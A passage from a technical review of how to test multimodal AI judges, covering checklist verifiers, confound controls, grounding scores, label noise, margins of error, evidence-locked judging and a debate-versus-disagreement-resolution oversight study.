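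C2 improves on the trained judge by 3.3 and 3.8 points. It uses over twice as many tokens, but it still led by about 2 to 3 points on one benchmark when the plain judge used the same amount of compute for majority voting. For Tulu3, rubrics from a stronger model helped far more.

The verifier's ability to reject rubrics matters most when many of them are bad. On the 300 pairs with both good and bad rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara raised the share of bad ones from 10% to 90%. The ordinary Qwen3 judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. With Tulu3, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 53% to 39% and C2's from 51% to 46%. Tulu3, the weaker model, did slightly worse with C2 when most rubrics were good, possibly because the verifier rejected some useful ones.

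Removing the misleading examples from training lowered average accuracy on three of the benchmarks from 64.5% to 60.9% for Tulu3 and from 83.5% to 80.7% for Qwen3. These drops were larger than those from removing either the trained planner or the trained verifier.

Kawabata and Sugawara also examined 80 Qwen3 rubrics from before the planner's training and 80 from after it, without knowing which were which:

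| Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Omits an important requirement | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| Includes an irrelevant item | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Too vague | 33.8% | 5.0% |
| Demands more than the task does | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| No problem found | 35.0% | 52.5% |

Training reduced the gaps and irrelevant items but increased the number of excessive demands, probably because the planner was generating items to distinguish the two responses.

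C2's way of labelling rubrics would work for images with little change, since it needs only a known winner and a model that can process the photograph. Rejecting a misleading checklist may be harder. A text judge can often spot an irrelevant item by comparing it with the instruction, but "What colour is the bicycle?" can seem reasonable even when the photograph contains no bicycle, so the verifier has to check the image. If the verifier misreads the image in the same way as the planner, it will probably label the checklist helpful. C2 also accepts or rejects a whole rubric, so an image judge could lose several good items because of one bad one unless the verifier learned to reject items separately.

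## When the checklist helps and when it does not

Compared with a plain judge, a judge that uses a checklist usually writes more text and follows a fixed format, and its developers have often trained it. Any of these differences could raise its accuracy even if the checklist items were useless, so a fair test has to separate their effects from the effect of the items.

### Four comparisons that isolate the checklist

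| Compare the checklist judge with | Explanation that this tests |
|---|---|
| a direct verdict after free-form reasoning of the same length | The judge did better because it reasoned for longer. |
| the same model, trained on the same pairs to give direct verdicts | The training produced the gain. |
| the same judge with a checklist written for another pair | Any list would have helped by making the judge more methodical. |
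| the same judge with a checklist written by people | The checklist did little because the planner wrote poor items. |

The second comparison is the one that DeltaRubric's abstract doesn't quantify.

The third needs some care because a checklist from another pair may ask about a bicycle when the photograph has none. Such questions could confuse the judge and make the real checklist look better than it is. A less confusing version asks about details of the same photograph on which both answers agree. The verifier can answer those questions, but its replies can't favour either answer.

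Comparing the planner's checklists with human-written ones is most useful when a checklist judge does badly. If the human-written items help and the planner's don't, the developer should improve the planner. If neither helps, the problem is in the verifier, the final decision or the whole approach.

Suppose a developer runs all four comparisons and gets these invented results:

| Judge | Accuracy |
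|---|---|
| Untrained, direct verdict | 48% |
| Trained, direct verdict | 64% |
| Trained, free-form reasoning of the same length | 68% |
| Trained, checklist from another pair | 68% |
| Trained, its own checklist | 71% |
| Trained, checklist written by people | 77% |

The developer could truthfully report a gain of 23 points, but only 3 of those points come from the content of the checklist's items. Better items could add another 6.

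### What reasoning alone can do

Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, show how much a judge can gain from reasoning without a checklist. In one task, an object moves among three cups. The frames show where it starts, each swap of the cups, and the covered cups at the end. The judge reads two accounts of the object's path, which start and end in the same places but differ in between, and picks the true one. A second task uses three switches instead of cups.

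Each pair of accounts comes with two videos. The first account is true of one video and the second is true of the other, and the judge succeeds only if it gets both right. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 25%. These are the results for 60 pairs, in per cent:

| Model | Direct verdict | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.2 | 100.0 |
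| GLM-4.5V | 9.2 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Molmo2-8B | 1.7 | 25.0 |

The reasoning itself seems to cause the gain. The reasoning prompt also included a checking procedure, but removing that procedure changed the results by at most 7.5 points. Weng and Huang also made the models answer partway through their own reasoning. The three models that improved still scored below 20% after 64 tokens, but between 62% and 84% after 256. A checklist and its replies can easily run to a few hundred tokens, so if researchers compare them with a one-letter verdict, they could attribute to the checklist a gain that any reasoning would have produced.

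In the cup task, the models failed at direct verdicts because they had to work out where the object was after every swap. When they received the object's positions as text, all four models got every pair right without reasoning. Most questions about photographs, such as what colour a coat is, don't require a chain of steps like this, so reasoning would probably add less.

Reasoning helped little on real footage and sometimes lowered accuracy. Weng and Huang tested the same models on 400 videos in which the judge first had to find the relevant event. Some false statements kept the event but changed a detail, such as whether some jars were partly hidden or fully visible when a phone first appeared. Reasoning did not significantly improve accuracy on these in the main test, although GLM's built-in reasoning mode raised its accuracy by 5.5 points in a separate test. On other false statements,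 which denied that the event happened, reasoning lowered accuracy by 23.5 points for Qwen and 22.9 for InternVL. The drops for the other two models were smaller and statistically uncertain.

The judges missed events and then reasoned as if those events had not happened. Of 440 wrong answers that Qwen gave after reasoning, 396 concluded that the event never happened. In another test, Qwen had to say whether something reappeared in a clip, without reading any candidate answers. Even when it reasoned first, it confirmed the reappearance in only 55% of the clips where the frames it received showed one.

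That question closely resembles a neutral checklist item about existence. A verifier with the same weakness would record a false "no" almost half the time, and the judge would then favour whichever answer denied that the event happened.

### Swapping, editing and auditing

A judge can also reach the right verdicts for bad reasons, so a developer needs to test what its verdicts depend on. The simplest test, which many judges fail, is to swap the order of the answers and see whether the judge still picks the same one. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges questions with two to four images to choose from and rotated the images through every position. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same image each time on 64.7% of the questions. The small model Gemma-4-E4B did so on only 20.4%, compared with 13.8% for random choice.

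Passing the swap test proves little by itself, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore pair changes that should not affect the verdict with changes that should. Their judges decide whether a simulated agent has completed its task in a grid world. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether it received the frames as one combined image or as separate ones, but it did so because it rejected almost everything, accepting only 6% of the successful runs. The scores are consistent with a sample of about 18 runs, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how the judges rank.

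Removing the image is another common test, but a judge's verdict can change when the image is missing even if the judge doesn't use the images it receives. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* reports that four commercial judges changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank and in 57% when it came from a different example. Four general-purpose open judges changed theirs in 24% of cases with a blank image and 41% with an image from a different example. A better test is to edit the photograph so that the right answer changes, for instance by turning a green coat blue, and check whether the verdict changes too.

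Individual items also need an audit. People can answer a sample of them from the photograph alone and compare their replies with the verifier's. They can also mark items that give away the preferred answer or fail to separate the two answers. Developers can then test whether the checklist affects the verdict by changing one recorded reply and rerunning the final step. For example, if the verifier recorded a yellow helmet, changing the record to white should make the item favour the other answer. If such changes never alter a verdict, even when the answers are close, the judge is not basing its choice on the checklist.

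### Why a low grounding score can mislead

A judge that keeps its verdict after an edit may have ignored the image, or it may have looked at the image and missed the edit. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* describes a way to separate the two. The researchers gave each judge a worked answer with one false visual claim, such as the wrong value for a bar in a chart. They then edited the image to make the claim true and calculated the verdict grounding score:

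$$\text{VGS} = P(\text{verdict changes after the edit}) - P(\text{verdict changes after re-encoding})$$

Re-encoding saves the image again without altering its content, so the second term removes changes that the judge makes even when the content is the same. A judge that never uses the image scores 0, and one that always reads it correctly scores 1.

The second measurement uses the original image. The judge scores two worked answers, one correct and one with a visual error. The detection rate *D* is how often the correct answer scores higher. Only the image reveals the error, so a judge that ignores the image should score the correct answer higher at most half the time.

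Under the researchers' assumptions, *D* equals the judge's accuracy at reading the original detail, and the first term of the grounding score equals its accuracy at reading the edited one. If *N* is the rate of changes after re-encoding, then

$$\text{accuracy lost on the edited image} = D - \text{VGS} - N$$

GPT-4o, for instance, had an average detection rate of 0.65 and a grounding score of 0.43. Of the 0.22 difference, 0.13 came from missed edits and 0.09 from unstable verdicts.

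Of the 36 combinations of nine judges and four datasets tested, six had a grounding score below 0.20 but a detection rate above one half. Anyone who relied on the grounding score alone would have rejected these judges for ignoring the image, although they were using it. In the clearest case, Llama 3.2 Vision detected every error in a set of science questions but had a grounding score of 0.

That case rests on only 22 questions. The researchers also found that turning the judges' numerical scores into verdicts hid some of the changes on this dataset, so the zero may partly reflect the scoring method. They give no confidence intervals for the detection rates, and rates just above one half could be due to chance. A judge that passes the detection test may still read images poorly. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge registered only 54% of the edits to details that it could otherwise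 read.

A checklist makes this diagnosis easier because the verifier's replies are recorded. If the coat is now blue and the reply is still "green", the verifier missed the edit. If the reply is "blue" and the verdict hasn't changed, the fault is in the final step.

### Wrong labels

Benchmark labels can also be wrong. In the VL-RewardBench pair about tracks in the snow, a judge that reads the photograph correctly loses a point. Zou and colleagues don't report how many such labels they corrected, and corrections can introduce new mistakes. In one published example, about the number of flags in a street, their caption gives the human choice as answer A, but the example itself lists answer B.

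If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the judge's, a judge with a true accuracy of *p* gets a measured accuracy of

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 77%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The difference between them shrinks from 10 points to 9, which is a minor problem.

Label errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. Suppose annotators sometimes skimmed the photograph and chose the more informative answer even though it contained a false detail. The benchmark would then mark a judge with the same habit correct and a checklist judge that found the false detail wrong, so it would understate what the checklist contributes.

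Benchmarks of hard pairs also tend to have a higher share of wrong labels. Suppose that 2% of a dataset's labels are wrong and a model judges 90% of the pairs correctly. If a researcher keeps only the pairs on which the model disagrees with the label, about 16% of those pairs have a wrong label, because the model also disagrees with a wrong label when it judges the pair correctly. VL-RewardBench selected its general and hallucination pairs in roughly this way. People then reviewed them, which must have removed many of the wrong labels but evidently not all.

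### Sampling error

A score also depends on which pairs happen to be in the benchmark. For accuracy *p* on *n* pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the margins are:

| Test | Pairs | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, overall | 1,250 | ±2.5 |
| its hallucination part | 749 | ±3.3 |
| its reasoning part | 318 | ±5.0 |
| its general part | 183 | ±6.6 |
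| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | ±6.9 |

The macro-average weights the small general part and the large hallucination part equally, so its margin, about 3.0 points, is wider than the margin for overall accuracy.

When two judges decide the same pairs, only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If the new judge gains *b* pairs and loses *c*, the margin for the difference is

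$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In *Rationale Matters*, the proxy reward added 38 correct verdicts on 1,247 pairs, or 3.0 percentage points. If the judge corrected 138 verdicts and made 100 new errors, the margin of error is 2.4 points and the improvement is probably real. If it corrected 219 and made 181 new errors, the margin of error is 3.1 points and the improvement could be chance. The overall scores would be the same in both cases, so researchers should publish the verdict on every pair.

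None of this accounts for the randomness of training. Two runs of the same method can produce judges of different quality, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

### The kinds of error in the test

A large, well-labelled benchmark can still favour the wrong judge if it contains the wrong kinds of error. Weng and Huang chose among eight judges, four models each with and without reasoning. When they picked the judge that was best at rejecting denials of an event, they always got InternVL without reasoning, which scored only 54.1% on statements with a changed detail. The judges they picked using changed details scored 63.0%.

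InternVL's success in rejecting denials depended little on the video. In the main test, it rejected 86.5% of them with the video and 74.6% without it.

Denials are also rare among real mistakes. Of 100 wrong answers by another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 73 had a content error and only 3 denied the event. When that model wrote five answers to each question, its first answer was right 44% of the time. The answer InternVL picked from the five was right about 48% of the time, and the one Qwen3-VL-32B picked was right about 53% of the time.

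Most of the tagged errors in VL-RewardBench concern whether something is in the picture. If a checklist improves a judge's score on that benchmark, a developer whose models mostly get numbers or positions wrong may not see the same gain.

### Deciding from frozen evidence

The most direct evidence against separating the checks from the verdict comes from text. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, took 1,500 pairs of text answers with human preferences from three datasets and had two judges decide each pair in four ways:

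- **Standard:** the judge reads both answers, explains its reasoning and decides.
- **Structured:** the judge lists criteria and exact evidence from both answers, then decides in the same call.
- **Evidence lock:** one call writes down the evidence and criteria without picking a winner. A second call decides from that record, without the question or the answers.
- **Pointwise lock:** separate calls assess each answer, and a third decides from the two assessments alone.

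With both answer orders, this makes 24,000 verdicts. The table gives agreement with people, in per cent:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| Structured | 76.0 | 75.6 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7 | 70.0 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3 | 69.2 |

Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT-5. It also did worse than standard judging on all three datasets with both judges. The share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places rose from 10.9% under standard judging to 18.9% under the evidence lock for Claude, and from 8.3% to 15.9% for GPT-5. Claude also wrote more than three times as many tokens with the evidence lock.

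The record probably left out important information. In an exploratory analysis, another model compared Claude's explanations with people's stated reasons. The explanations included the decisive reason 73.4% of the time under standard judging and 65.2% under the evidence lock.

Singh changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change made the judge worse. The locked judge used an extra call, couldn't revise the record and couldn't reread the answers. MirageCheck also freezes its record but lets its final step read both answers, and it did better than a plain check. The domain may matter too, because a verifier can fully record a fact like "the helmet is yellow", while a note that one answer has a warmer tone leaves out most of what a reader would respond to. A sensible design for images would freeze the verifier's observations and let the final step read the answers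 alongside them.

The comparison between standard and structured judging gives more reason to doubt checklists. Both judges reasoned before answering under either method, so this comes fairly close to the test against free-form reasoning. Listing criteria and evidence first changed agreement by +0.7 points for Claude and −0.2 for GPT-5, both within sampling error, so the extra structure had no measurable benefit for these strong text judges. A checklist for images might still help, because it makes the verifier look at the photograph again for facts that neither answer can supply.

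### Following a named criterion

A checklist also depends on the judge answering the question it is given, not the broader question of which answer is better. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 425 pairs of answers about images. Nine doctoral students compared the answers on separate criteria, such as completeness, clarity and freedom from hallucination. In 315 of the pairs, one answer was better on one criterion and worse on another. Twenty-five models then each judged the pairs one criterion at a time.

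The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got every criterion right for 32.8% of the open-ended pairs and 53.2% of the reasoning pairs. These figures are low mostly because a single wrong judgement fails the whole pair. The model was right on 69.7% of individual open-ended judgements, and each pair had about 3.3 of them. If its mistakes were independent, it would get every judgement right for about 30% of pairs.

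For some pairs of answers, people preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on another. On 35% of the open-ended pairs with such conflicts, o4-mini never favoured different answers on criteria where people had. It got both sides of a conflict right 43.1% of the time, compared with about 49% if its mistakes were independent and it had its usual accuracy. Its overall impression of an answer apparently affected its judgments on individual criteria, even though it judged each one in a separate call.

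Factual criteria weren't reliably easier to judge. On freedom from hallucination in open-ended answers, GPT-5 scored highest at 75.7%, and o4-mini scored 65.8%. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained as a judge, scored 29.8%, far below chance.

Xiong and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by discarding every pair on which three strong judges agreed, and newer models would probably do better. Their criteria are also much broader than checklist items. To decide "Which answer has fewer hallucinations?", the judge has to find the false claims, compare them and pick an answer. A checklist question such as "What colour is the coat?" requires none of these steps and gives the judge no answer to favour.

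Vu and colleagues found a more extreme result with 309 questions that show the outputs of competing computer-vision methods, such as depth maps or edited photographs, and ask which is best on a criterion like sharpness. The right answer is the output that was claimed to be best in the original research paper. The best of 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 68.6%, compared with 32.2% expected by chance.

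When Vu and colleagues replaced the criterion with "Which output is better overall?", six judges lost only 1.6 to 8.7 points and kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. When the researchers instead used blank images or images from another question, all six fell to about chance. The judges were therefore using the images but almost ignoring the criterion.

That conclusion may be too harsh. The right answer is always the source paper's own method or a variant of it, and a new method that gives the sharpest output may well give the best one overall, so a judge could follow the criterion and still lose very little accuracy when it is removed. Conflicts like those in Multi-Crit are a better test. A developer can build them into a checklist test by choosing pairs in which the more polished answer gets a particular detail wrong. The judge will then find the error only if it answers the checklist item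 instead of following its general impression.

### Focusing on the disagreement

A disagreement checklist points the judge to where two answers differ. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a related idea on difficult text-only multiple-choice questions. Two strong models, the consultants, gave different answers, one of them right, and a weaker model judged between them. In a debate, each consultant defended its own answer for up to five turns. In disagreement resolution, the consultants looked for the crux, the specific premise or step they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer.

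The table gives the percentage accuracy of two weak judges, averaged over three sets of questions. In the first row, the judge reads an argument from each consultant, and the consultants don't interact.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate with both pairs of consultants. But when the consultants were GPT-4o and Claude, independent arguments had the highest average score because of one especially hard set of questions, Humanity's Last Exam, on which they scored about 19 points higher than disagreement resolution with each judge. On the other two sets, disagreement resolution scored higher in three of the four comparisons.

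The benefit also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues ranked three judges by how well they answered the questions unaided. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can extract useful information from a full debate that is lost when the discussion ends in agreement. However, both losses are smaller than the margin of error for a single accuracy score, which is about 5 points because these consultants had only 367 questions.

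If the same holds for images, a checklist would help a weak judge that can't find the important detail in two long answers, but could hold back a strong one by narrowing its attention to a few points. But the gains from BIRCH were largest for strong judges. A weak judge may need the most help finding what to check and also be the least able to check it.

The analogy is limited because the judge in this experiment, GPT-4o mini, adopted the consultants' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. Its accuracy therefore depended on which consultant conceded, and the consultants sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. By contrast, two written answers about a photograph don't change in response to each other, and the verifier can settle their disagreement by looking at the picture.
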